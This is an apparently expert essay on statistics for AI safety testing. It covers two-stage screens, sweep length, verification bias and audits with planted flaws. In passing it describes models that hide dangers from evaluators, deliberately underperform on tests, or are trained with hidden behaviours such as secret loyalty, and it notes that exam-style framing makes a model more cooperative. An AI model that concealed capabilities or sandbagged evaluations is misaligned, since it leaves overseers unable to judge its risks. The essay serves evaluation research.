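In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answers science questions and made it worse at chemistry. A tester who already knew about the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. An automated tester that had to find it needed more, but did much better than testers who followed a fixed plan. In another, the automated tester examined a real system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The tester learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told what they were.

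Zhou and colleagues proved that a tester who is free to change strategy can't validly pass a model before using up a budget set in advance. After 30 unsuccessful tries, nobody can know what the tester would have found by the hundredth. Evidence for a pass begins to count only when the budget is used up, and even then it may not be enough.

Even then, the model has passed only that tester's search. In the simulations, testers with a poor fixed plan often passed systems that had a real weakness. The statistics were correct, because those testers were unlikely to find the weakness, but a reader who saw only the word "passed" would be badly misled.

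### Assumptions that safety testing strains

The error rates of Wald's test hold only if each prompt is an independent try. If the 110 clean responses come from 11 questions, each asked in ten near-identical versions, a model that fails 5% of questions can have a 57% chance (0.95^11) of passing them all, not 1%. Variants can also cause false alarms, because two early failures might come from the same question. The simplest remedy is to count only one version of each question.

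The order of the prompts also matters. If a benchmark starts with easy prompts and ends with hard ones, a test that stops after 110 may never reach the hard ones. Pilditch recommends shuffling the prompts. The software that optstop works with can do this, but doesn't by default.

These methods also assume that the model stays the same during testing. Outside testers often receive a new checkpoint partway through, or the developer adjusts a filter. If testers have 60 clean responses from the old version and 50 from the new one, they can't count them as 110 from either version. A new version that fails 5% of the time would still have an 8% chance of giving 50 clean responses in a row.

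An imperfect judge makes Wald's test less reliable too. With the judge from the earlier example, which catches 76% of failures and flags 2% of safe responses, the tester will refer a model 71% of the time instead of 6% when its failure rate is an acceptable 1%. Even if a person confirms every flag before it is counted, the failures the judge overlooks raise the test's miss rate from 1% to about 6%. Ling and colleagues also advise keeping the same judge, prompts and model settings throughout, since changing any of them can change the result.

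These rules are hardest to apply to red-teaming, because a good red-teamer keeps changing methods. Suppose a red-teamer gets 80 refusals with ordinary requests, then discovers that the model is more cooperative when the request looks like a chemistry exam. The 80 refusals don't measure how the model responds to exam-style requests. If one of those requests produces a confirmed failure, the red-teamer can refer the category at once, because a failure counts however it was found. But if the model refuses 30 of them, the red-teamer can't add those refusals to the earlier 80 and clear the category at 110. The new method needs its own count.

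## How should a fixed number of days be divided between the stages?

Testers can't count on stopping early to free up time, so they still have to plan how to divide their days between the sweep and the deep tests. The worked example allotted two of its ten days to the sweep without explanation. Two days is a reasonable choice, but only for a team of that size with deep tests of that length.

### How long should the sweep last?

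As before, the team has ten working days for 12 harm categories, three of which are dangerous. It runs one deep test at a time, and each test takes two days and has a sensitivity of 90%.

Now suppose the team can choose the length of the sweep, and every extra day halves the share of dangerous categories that the sweep misses. After d days, its sensitivity is:

1 − 0.5^d

That gives 50% after one day, 75% after two and 94% after four. The false-alarm rate stays at 10%. For a four-day sweep, the calculation goes like this:

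- The sweep refers 3 × 0.94 + 9 × 0.10 ≈ 3.7 categories on average, of which 2.8 are dangerous.
- Six days remain, enough for three deep tests, so the team can examine 3/3.7, or 81%, of the referred categories.
- It finds 2.8 × 0.81 × 0.9 ≈ 2.0 dangerous categories.

| Days of sweep | Sensitivity | Categories referred | Deep tests that fit | Dangerous categories found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 5 | 1.1 |
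| 1 | 50% | 2.4 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 75% | 3.2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 88% | 3.5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 94% | 3.7 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 98% | 3.9 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 3.9 | 1 | 0.7 |

The team does badly if it skips the sweep or spends most of its time on it. Without a sweep, it has to pick five categories blindly, and most of its deep tests go to harmless ones. After a six-day sweep, it knows almost exactly where the dangers are but has time to examine only two of them. Extending the sweep from one day to two doesn't reduce the number of deep tests, because the team can fit four into either the nine or the eight days that remain.

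Sweeps of two and four days find the same number of dangerous categories, but the two-day sweep clears 0.75 dangerous categories on average, and the four-day sweep only 0.19. After the four-day sweep, another 0.54 are still waiting for a deep test when time runs out, but the team can honestly report those as undecided. That's a good reason to prefer four days if the final report matters more than the number of dangers found.

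These figures use average numbers of referrals, but a real sweep might refer one category or seven. Accounting for every possible number changes each result by less than 0.1. The table also assumes that the team leaves spare deep tests unused. The team has about 1.6 spare tests after a one-day sweep, and using them on randomly chosen cleared categories would raise its total from 1.4 to 1.6.

The best sweep length also depends on the base rate, which the team doesn't know. If only one category is dangerous, a four-day sweep finds an average of 0.84 dangerous categories and a two-day sweep finds 0.68. If six are dangerous, the two-day sweep finds more, 3.2 compared with 2.4, because the four-day sweep refers twice as many categories as the team can examine.

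The halving rule is invented. A real sweep has blind spots that more time doesn't remove, so its sensitivity probably levels off well below 100%. A tester could roughly estimate the real curve from old sweeps by checking how many of the categories that turned out to be dangerous had crossed the trigger by the end of each day.

### More teams, shorter windows and set-up time

The next table varies the example, with figures calculated over every possible number of referrals. Using averages instead would be misleading when the referrals nearly fill the places. For two teams and a six-day sweep, for example, averages would give 2.7 dangerous categories found, but the exact figure is 2.5.

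| Situation | Best length of sweep | Dangerous categories found | Found with no sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, ten days | 2 to 4 days | 2.0 to 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Two teams, ten days | 4 to 6 days | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Three teams, ten days | no sweep | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| One team, five days | 1 day | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| One team, 20 days | 6 to 10 days | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| One team, ten days, each deep test takes three | 3 or 4 days | 1.4 | 0.7 |

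Three teams can test all 12 categories in eight days, so they don't need a sweep. With two teams, the sweep adds little. It helps most when deep tests are scarce. In a five-day window, it doubles the number of dangers found, though the team still misses two of the three dangers.

The last row adds a day of set-up to every deep test, perhaps to build a test network or brief an expert, and the team finds about a third fewer dangers. It can avoid much of this loss by doing the set-up for the most likely categories while the sweep runs. Losing a single day at the start to access problems or debugging does much less harm, because a three-day sweep leaves a spare day anyway.

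The team can also start expert review before the sweep finishes. A category that is far over its trigger on the first afternoon can go to an expert that evening. The sweep itself can also be split into stages. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who start with part of a large benchmark and run the rest only if the early scores come close to an area of concern.

### The AIR-Bench experiment

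Under all these plans, the deep tests go mainly to whatever the sweep flagged. An experiment by Broadwater and Broadwater shows how much a sweep can miss in the part it didn't flag, and how a tester might search that part. The units are individual prompts instead of harm categories, and the deep test collects more responses to the same prompt.

The study tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on AIR-Bench, a benchmark of 5,694 prompts built around the risks named in regulations and company policies. It collected five responses to each prompt, then 150 new responses to each in a separate run.

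| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 responses | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 responses | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that were clean in the first run | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of those, prompts that failed in the second run | 790 (16%) | 214 (3.8%) |

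The unsafe-response rate hardly changed, while the number of prompts known to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Both can happen because a prompt that fails once in 50 tries contributes a 2% failure rate to the average however often the tester repeats it, but its chance of failing at least once is only 10% in five tries and 95% in 150. The short run was therefore long enough to estimate how often the model fails but far too short to identify which prompts make it fail.

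Broadwater and Broadwater then asked whether the short run could predict where the hidden failures were. They trained a program on the five-response results, using the wording and meaning of each prompt, and had it rank the clean prompts by risk. They did not train it on the results of the long run. When it scored a prompt, its training data also excluded other prompts with the same intent, because including them would have made the task too easy.

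For Qwen, the riskiest tenth of the clean prompts contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures, or 25%. For Gemma, it contained 40 of 214, or 19%. A random tenth would contain about 10%.

Much simpler rankings did nearly as well. One ranked each clean prompt by how many of the 20 prompts closest to it in meaning had failed. Its top tenth contained 2.3 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth for Qwen and 1.8 times as many for Gemma, compared with 2.5 and 1.9 for the trained program. A tester could do this in an afternoon. Putting the longest prompts first was unreliable, since it helped with Gemma but did worse than chance with Qwen.

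The comparison with a random tenth favors ranking a bit, though. Giving 150 responses to each of a tenth of Qwen's clean prompts takes about as many responses as giving 15 more to all of them. On average, the even spread would find at least as many failing prompts, and possibly many more. Broadwater and Broadwater don't report this comparison, so the advantage of ranking could be much smaller than 2.5-fold.

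The judge's errors are also a concern. Its labels matched a human reader's on 80% of 200 responses, and with 150 responses per prompt, even rare false alarms add up. If it wrongly flagged just 0.12% of safe responses at random, that alone would make 16% of perfectly safe prompts look like hidden failures. The same judge flagged far fewer of Gemma's clean prompts, so a constant error rate can't explain the whole Qwen result, but it might explain some of it.

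It's also unclear how far the result extends to leading models, which are much larger and refuse more. On StrongREJECT, with Qwen told to be careful, only two of the 309 clean prompts later failed the same kind of safety check, and the ranking put one of them in its top tenth. Two cases are too few to judge a ranking, and a sweep of a well-behaved model will often produce about that many.

### Estimating a rate or sorting categories

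Standard theories for dividing a limited number of tests have different aims, so a tester who uses the wrong one could put most of the effort in the wrong place.

If the aim is to estimate an overall failure rate, the classic answer is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The tester divides the prompts into groups and gives each group a number of tests in proportion to:

size of the group × standard deviation of its results

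For pass-or-fail results with failure rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is 50%. Suppose 90% of requests are ordinary and fail 1% of the time, while 10% are risky and fail 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 tests, Neyman allocation gives about 660 to the ordinary requests and 340 to the risky ones, while a proportional split gives 900 and 100. The tester then weights each group's failure rate by its share of all requests, which gives an overall rate of 3.9%. Neyman allocation needs about 39% fewer tests than the proportional split to reach the same precision.

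The formula needs failure rates that nobody knows yet. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, worked around this by asking a smaller model each question ten times. They grouped the questions by how much the smaller model's answers disagreed, then gave more tests of the larger model to the groups with more disagreement. On average, this reduced the number of tests needed for a given precision by 22.9%.

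Liu and colleagues adjusted the split only gently, so that no group got more than about 1.7 times as many tests per question as another. Rival methods that weighted each question by the small model's uncertainty did no better than random sampling, because the two models were often uncertain about different things. A sweep is also an imperfect guide, so the same caution seems wise. For example, a tester who applied Neyman's formula directly would give no further tests to a group with no failures in the sweep. Liu and colleagues used knowledge benchmarks, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to safety prompts.

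A screen usually aims instead to put each category on the correct side of a line. Statisticians call this a thresholding bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machines that a player with limited money has to choose between. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare it to an exam with a pass mark, as opposed to a contest for the top few places.

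Here the best plan gives most of the tests to the categories nearest the line. The number of tests for each one should be proportional to:

1 / (distance from the line)²

Suppose the trigger is 40 and three categories seem to score 42, 45 and 60. These scores are 2, 5 and 20 points above the trigger, so out of 117 further tests the categories should get 100, 16 and 1 respectively. The category at 60 is clearly above the trigger, and the tester would learn nothing useful about it from more sweeping.

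A category exactly on the line would use up the whole budget, so Locatelli and colleagues add a tolerance to every distance. With a tolerance of three points, the split becomes roughly 81, 32 and 4. Their procedure runs each test once, then repeatedly tests the category with the smallest value of √(tests so far) × (estimated distance + tolerance). The tester doesn't need to know the budget in advance, which is useful if they might lose a day without warning. The procedure also works if each category has its own trigger.

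Locatelli and colleagues minimise the chance of making any mistake. In *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019) minimise the expected number of categories on the wrong side of the line, which is closer to the calculation at the start of this section. Both methods count a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so a tester who worries more about misses should first lower the line, using the cost-based rule.

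### Following the failures

Red-teamers usually have a third aim, to find as many serious failures as possible, which shifts effort from borderline cases to the worst ones. Several recent programs do this with Thompson sampling. The program draws a random failure rate for each category from the range that fits the results so far, then tests the category with the highest draw. A category with few tests has a wide range, so it still gets picked occasionally.

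*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 99 tests that looks like a small two-stage screen. The first 12 tests covered 12 risk categories once each and found no weaknesses. The 13th gave the first sign of one, and from then on the program put 58 of the remaining 87 tests into the two weakest categories.

That left 29 tests for the other ten categories, or about three each on top of the first pass. A category that fails 10% of the time would have about a 66% chance of passing all four tests. Dividing the tests this way therefore helps explore a weakness but gives little evidence that the other categories are safe. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their failure rates describe what the search found and don't estimate how common failures are in real use.

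*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) measured the benefit of adaptive testing by replaying 824 recorded trials of an AI agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks. It scored each task from 1 to 5 by how harmful a failure would be, with irreversible actions at the top. With only 50 trials, its version of Thompson sampling reached 86% of the highest possible harm-weighted failure total, while spreading the trials evenly reached 25%. A simpler rule, which mostly chose the task with the highest harm score multiplied by failure rate so far, reached 82%. By 700 trials, even spreading had reached 81% and the adaptive methods were close to the maximum.

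The saving came largely from avoiding tasks that never failed. Those tasks took up 34% of the trials under even spreading and less than 3% under Thompson sampling.

This is encouraging for short testing windows, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The agent failed in more than 40% of trials under even spreading, so the program soon had failures to follow, whereas a safety sweep may produce none. The total also counts repeated failures of the same task. For a screen, ten failures in one category are little more useful than two, since either would lead to a referral. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury say that a task with few trials shouldn't count as verified safe.

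A tester can combine these aims by first testing every category evenly, to get a meaningful result for each, and then running extra tests on those near the triggers to settle the doubtful cases. Searching for failures makes sense only after that. The estimated failure rate shouldn't include results from this search because, as Ling and colleagues point out, prompts chosen this way may no longer represent the whole benchmark.

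### Using the results of both stages

After a deep test, the tester has two sets of results for the same category, one from the sweep and one from the deep test. The tester might use the sweep only to decide which categories get a deep test, then judge each of those categories by its deep-test results alone. Geneticists looking for genes linked to a disease also work in two stages. They test a huge number of genetic markers on some of their volunteers, then test only the most promising markers on the rest. Their standard practice used to be to count a marker as a discovery only if the second group's results were convincing on their own.

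*Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006) showed that combining the data from both stages almost always detects more real links, even though the combined data must meet a stricter standard. This held even when a link's strength differed between the stages. The advantage matters most when the first stage uses at least 30% of the volunteers and passes on at least 1% of the markers. A safety sweep would normally pass on far more than 1% of its categories.

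The stricter standard is necessary because some candidates reach the second stage by luck. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in a category, and three failures in 100 prompts trigger a referral. The sweeps that lead to a referral will average 3.3 failures. If the tester adds 200 new prompts with the expected two failures, the combined rate is about 1.8%, nearly double the true one. The tester should therefore estimate the failure rate from the new prompts alone, but can use all 300 for the verdict as long as the final limit accounts for the selection.

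The double-sampling plan described earlier works this way, since it adds up the failures from both sets of 120 prompts. If the tester judged the second set alone and referred the category at three failures, the false-alarm rate would rise from 10% to 11% and the miss rate from 0.8% to 1.0%. These increases are small, but avoiding them requires no extra testing.

Adding up raw counts makes sense only if both stages use the same kind of prompt, the same judge and the same version of the model. *Marker selection for whole-genome association studies with two-stage designs* describes an alternative that combines the statistics from each stage without assuming that the stages are alike. A tester who has a quiz score from the sweep and an expert's report from the deep test can similarly combine the two using odds.

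In the running example, a category starts with odds of 1 to 3 of being dangerous. A flag from the two-day sweep multiplies those odds by 0.75/0.10 = 7.5, to 2.5 to 1. If the deep test never raises a false alarm, a clean result from it divides the odds by ten, to 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that the category is dangerous. Ignoring the sweep would give 3%. The 20% figure assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the tests tend to miss the same dangerous categories, the deep test is less likely to miss one that the sweep flagged, so the true chance for a flagged category with a clean deep test is below 20%.

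Even if the deep test finds nothing, the alarm may still have pointed to a real problem. The tester should at least find out what set it off before reporting the category as safe.

Geneticists also have formulas for dividing volunteers between the stages, usually to reach a required accuracy at the lowest cost. According to *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010), the best division depends mainly on the number of markers and hardly at all on how strongly a gene affects the disease. AI testers have a harder choice, because in the running example the best sweep changes with the number of dangerous categories.

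### Deep tests that have to start early

Some deep tests take longer than the full ten days. The laboratory trial of novices mentioned earlier lasted eight weeks. More money can pay for more participants, but it can't make cells grow faster or shorten the time a beginner needs to learn a technique.

The Frontier Model Forum says developers can finish comparisons based mostly on automated benchmarks within days. It says that tests of whether a model removes a particular obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, take from a few days to a couple of weeks near a capability threshold, and longer if the first findings need investigating. The Forum gives no duration for simulations of a whole attack, a category that includes many studies with human participants, but it calls them extremely resource-intensive and says they may not be feasible for every model.

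The latest day a deep test can start is the length of the window minus the length of the test. An eight-day expert study in a ten-day window has to begin by the end of day two, so a four-day sweep would finish too late. One solution is to sweep the categories with the longest deep tests first. A two-day sweep that covers six categories a day could include biology on the first day and produce its result by that evening.

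Another option is to start the deep test without waiting for the sweep, and stop it if the sweep gives strong evidence that the category is harmless. In the running example, a deep test started before the sweep's result goes to a harmless category 75% of the time, compared with 29% after a flag. This wastes a lot of testing on ordinary harms, but the team loses very little by starting at once on the most severe ones, because the cost-based rule refers nearly every category in that group anyway.

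Much of the preparation doesn't need the model. A team can recruit participants, sign contracts with experts and build the test network weeks ahead. Developers have an advantage in preparing because they can watch a model's scores during training and anticipate a jump. Outside testers can prepare for the right category only if the developer shares what it has seen.

Testing an earlier checkpoint gives developers more time, but the released model may differ from the one they tested. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers are exploring automated checks of whether a later version is still close enough to the tested one. It considers these methods "not yet reliable", so developers make cautious assumptions about how much a model might still improve.

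The Frontier Model Forum suggests running the slowest studies periodically to measure the risk from AI models in general, then applying the results to representative models. That seems to be the only practical way to use an eight-week trial when new models appear every few months. But someone still has to decide whether a new model is similar enough to the ones in the trial, and they would probably rely on the same benchmarks as the sweep. The old trial is least informative about a model that is much more capable than earlier ones, even though such a model most needs a trial.

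If a study can't finish in time, a developer can add safeguards adequate for the worst plausible result and complete the study during a limited release. This is reasonable when the risk is misuse by people with few resources, who need easy access to the model to do much harm. It does much less to reduce the risk that the model could act on its own or be stolen before release.

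## How do misses carry through to the final verdict, and how can they be counted?

However well a team divides its days, its sweep will clear some dangerous categories. The deep tests can't correct those mistakes because the team runs them only on categories the sweep flagged, so the whole screen can't catch more dangerous categories than the sweep does. The sweep's misses are also hard to count, since nobody finds out what a deep test of a cleared category would have shown.

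### Why the screen can't beat its sweep

The screen catches a dangerous category only if the sweep flags it and the deep test then detects the danger. The share of dangerous categories it catches is:

overall sensitivity = sweep's sensitivity × deep test's sensitivity among flagged categories

The second factor is at most 100%, so the overall sensitivity cannot exceed the sweep's. In the running example, the overall sensitivity is 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5%, provided the team has time to test everything the sweep flags. A perfect deep test would raise it to 75%, while a sweep with 90% sensitivity would raise it to 81%.

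The example has three dangerous categories. If errors are independent across categories, the screen catches all three 31% of the time (0.675^3) and misses at least one 69% of the time. On average it passes 0.975 dangerous categories, because the sweep clears 0.75 and the deep test misses another 0.225.

As calculated earlier, a cleared category still has an 8.5% chance of being dangerous.

### When errors go together

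These figures assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated, but they are often related, for reasons such as evaluation awareness. Suppose the deep test still catches 90% of all dangerous categories, but the sweep also misses the remaining 10%. The deep test then catches everything dangerous that the sweep flags, and the overall sensitivity rises to 75%, the maximum possible with this sweep. However, deep-testing the cleared categories would undercount the sweep's misses. Out of 100 dangerous categories, the sweep misses 25, and the deep test can detect only 15 of those.

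Errors can also be correlated across categories. Suppose one model in four recognises the sweep as a test and hides every danger from it, while the sweep catches every danger in the other three. The sweep's sensitivity is still 75% on average. The hiding doesn't work on the deep test, which catches its usual 90%.

| | Unrelated errors | Sweep and deep test share blind spots | One model in four hides everything from the sweep |
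|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sensitivity | 67.5% | 75% | 67.5% |
| Chance of missing at least one of three dangers | 69% | 58% | 45% |
| Chance of missing all three | 3% | 2% | 25% |
| Share of cleared categories that are dangerous | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% on average, but 27% for the model that hides |
| Share of the sweep's misses that a deep test would find | 90% | 60% | 90% |

The last column has the lowest chance of at least one miss, but it is probably the worst of the three because a quarter of the models pass with all their dangers undetected. A tester who knew only the sweep's average sensitivity couldn't tell the three cases apart.

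### What a miss switches off

Developers use test results to decide which further checks a model needs, so a miss can cancel later checks that might have caught the error. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against a misaligned model if the model reaches High in any of the three main categories. If OpenAI wrongly rates a model below High in all three, it can skip that report. OpenAI also says it may seek outside tests of its safeguards "in particular" for models above High.

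A miss can also leave a model less secure. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would have kept a missed model under its ASL-2 security standard, which it expected to stop most opportunistic attackers. The ASL-3 standard aimed to protect models against theft by any non-state group. If someone steals the model before the developer discovers the error, the developer can't add the missing safeguards to the stolen copy.

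A miss also weakens the developer's public argument that the model is safe. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to document why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might change that. A new tool that makes the model more capable might be one such condition. But if the sweep missed a danger, the argument was already wrong on the day of release, and there may never be a change in conditions that prompts anyone to review it.

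The damage from a miss depends on what else supports the safety argument. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that their models won't commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. It says this argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", meaning the model can't commit such sabotage. One missed ability could defeat such an argument, whereas an argument that also relied on monitoring would still have some support. Anthropic adds that a developer might cover a broad group of models with a single analysis. In that case, the same miss could affect all of them.

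### How small steps add up

A cleared model often becomes the baseline for the next one. Anthropic's old rule limited the resulting drift by requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute over the last fully assessed model. If a developer used the same threshold but compared each model only with the last release, three successive threefold increases would raise effective compute 27-fold without triggering a full assessment.

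Version 3.4 gives weaker protection because Anthropic now compares a new model with those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, and a model can join that group without new deep tests. Small changes between models could therefore add up from one Risk Report to the next, unless Anthropic chooses to look further back.

Later releases give testers more chances to notice a danger, but testers reuse many of the same prompts, so they can miss the same danger for years. If each sweep independently had a 25% chance of missing a danger, three in a row would all miss it only 1.6% of the time (0.25^3).

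### Models that inherit a clearance

Developers also make new models from old ones by fine-tuning a model on extra data, distilling it (training another model to imitate it), or quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on less hardware). If OpenAI rated the original model below High, it normally adds no safety measures for these versions unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in ability.

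This seems reasonable for quantizing, which is unlikely to make a model more capable. It is riskier for fine-tuning, which can change a model's tendencies with fairly little data. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave models hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, by training them on 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary. OpenAI's rule concerns abilities, so a developer that followed it would still need a separate check for changes in tendencies.

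A miss also affects more models when new versions inherit the original's verdict. If a developer makes ten versions of a model whose danger the sweep missed, 11 dangerous models may be in use based on one test. Running a sweep with fresh prompts on some of the ten would also check the original, because a danger found in a version may already have been there.

### Why the sweep's sensitivity looks too high

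If nobody runs deep tests on cleared categories, the developer knows only about dangers the sweep flagged. The sweep then appears to have a sensitivity of 100%, whether the true figure is 95% or 30%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises because doctors are much more likely to order the definitive test for patients whose first test was positive. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that if researchers leave out the patients who never had the definitive test, they overestimate both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

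Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 imaginary patients:

| Result of the scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Had cancer, according to the biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

The scan's sensitivity was about 57%, although it had flagged 50 of the 55 cancers found by biopsy, or 91%. The 91% is too high because only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans had a biopsy. Five of those 40 had cancer, which suggests that about 50 of all 400 did. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests that about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans did. The scan therefore caught about 67 of an estimated 117 cancers.

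This calculation is called the Begg-Greenes correction. It assumes that the patients who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result. An AI developer could easily break this assumption. If staff deep-test a cleared category because something about it worries them, the correction will probably overestimate the sweep's misses. It could underestimate them if staff choose categories that are quick to test.

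### Too few misses to count

The correction also becomes very unstable when there are few misses, which is what a good sweep should produce. Cronin and Vickers varied the number of cancers found among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans:

| Missed cancers found in 40 biopsies | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected sensitivity | 57% | 63% | 69% | 77% | 87% | 100% |

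Going from two missed cancers to one raises the sensitivity by ten percentage points, even though only one patient in 500 has a different result. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. A study of a cervical cancer test with 435 participants reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no misses. One miss would have reduced it to 70%. In a heart disease study of 14,273 patients that had found 32 misses, changing that number to 25 or 40 moved the sensitivity by only about three points.

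An AI tester with 12 categories per release is much closer to the first study than to the second. Broadwater and Broadwater avoided the problem in the AIR-Bench experiment by retesting every prompt, but few testers could do this with whole harm categories.

Using a weaker check for cleared categories causes a different error. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the definitive test, and the researchers judged the other 74 by whether signs of a blood clot appeared later. A weaker check like this tends to make the first test look better than it is. An AI developer would have the same problem if it sent flagged categories to outside experts but checked the cleared ones with another benchmark.

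### Random deep tests of cleared categories

The most direct remedy is to pick some cleared categories at random and give them the full deep test. In the running example, the team has time for four deep tests per release and, after testing everything the sweep flags, has about one left over on average. It could use these to run 18 random audits over 20 releases without needing more days.

Suppose all 18 are clean. By the same reasoning as for a clean run of prompts, the 95% upper bound on the share of cleared categories that are dangerous comes from solving:

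(1 − p)^18 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 15%

Over 20 releases, the sweep would clear about 177 categories and flag about 45 dangerous ones. If 15% of the cleared categories were dangerous, the sweep would have missed about 27, giving it a sensitivity of 62%. Even after 36 days of expert work, the audits are therefore consistent with any sensitivity from 62% to 100%. If 8.5% of the cleared categories were dangerous, as in the example, all 18 audits would still come back clean about 20% of the time.

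The bound also assumes that the deep test is perfect. If it finds only 90% of the dangers in cleared categories, the bound rises to 17%. If it shares blind spots with the sweep and finds only 60% of them, the bound rises to 26%.

Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 clean audits. Developers could reach that number sooner by pooling their results, but the combined figure would be meaningful only if their sweeps were similar enough. Random audits also catch a few dangers, because they are the only part of the process that can find what the sweep missed. One audit per release would raise overall sensitivity from 67.5% to about 70%.

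A lottery can favour the more suspicious categories. The team might audit half of the categories that scored just below the trigger and a tenth of the others. To estimate the total number of misses, it would count each miss found in the first group as two and each miss found in the second as ten. This finds more dangers for the same effort, though a single miss in the second group would change the estimate a lot. The team should draw the categories after the sweep and keep to the draw, since people under time pressure will be tempted to swap a difficult category for an easy one.

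### Planting failures to see who finds them

Testers can create dangerous cases themselves instead of waiting for real misses. Software engineers tried a similar method decades ago, adding artificial defects to a program before testing it. If testers find eight of ten planted defects, their sensitivity appears to be 80%. If they also find 16 real defects, the program probably has about 20 real defects in total.

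This method works only if planted defects are as hard to find as real ones. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, report the objection that planted defects are much easier to find. If so, the method overstates the share of real defects that testers find.

AI researchers can plant a flaw in a model by training the model to have it. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues used four training methods for each behaviour. They then had an AI investigator question the models and give up to ten guesses about what was wrong, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

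The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had another AI model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that inspected or changed the target model's internal workings helped less overall, and one of them cut the success rate to 22.3%.

The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but lost most of its advantage when the model had learned from example conversations and had also had the stronger training against confessing. A developer could therefore make its testers look good or bad by choosing an easy or a hard way to plant the flaw, and nobody knows which way produces flaws most like those that arise by accident.

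Some of the tools uncovered useful evidence, but the investigator didn't call on them often enough, couldn't separate the evidence from the noise, or didn't turn it into the right guess. The product rule therefore applies within a single test, because the investigator has to obtain the evidence and then interpret it correctly.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also describes this kind of exercise under a time limit. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team had 160 person-hours, about a week for four people, to identify those two. It missed one of them and wrongly flagged all three of the other models, so it classified only one of the five correctly.

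The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the underperforming models to full performance, and the team found the one it had missed. But some models that were not deliberately underperforming also improved, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Training succeeded in removing deliberate underperformance but was much less useful for detecting it.

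Taylor and colleagues say that the exercise was too small to estimate detection rates. Finding one of two underperforming models is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Even finding 15 out of 20 would leave a range of 51% to 91%. Models with nothing to detect are still worth including, because they show whether testers succeed only by flagging every model. *AuditBench* has no such models, so its results don't measure false alarms.

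Neither exercise tested a full sweep across many harm categories. A developer could test such a sweep by including a model with a planted danger in its normal testing without telling the testers. It would learn most by planting several kinds of danger in several ways and reporting the results separately.

### Comparing what two teams find

Two teams working separately can estimate how much both have missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists who count animals by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch have marks. If the first team finds n1 flaws, the second finds n2, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

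N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found half of all flaws. That gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 different flaws between them, so about 4 remain.

The method suits counting individual flaws, such as ways around a safeguard, but is no use for counting dangerous categories when there are only about three. It also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. If there are 30 flaws but neither team can find ten of them, the teams could produce the same lists as if there were only 20, and the estimate would still be 20.

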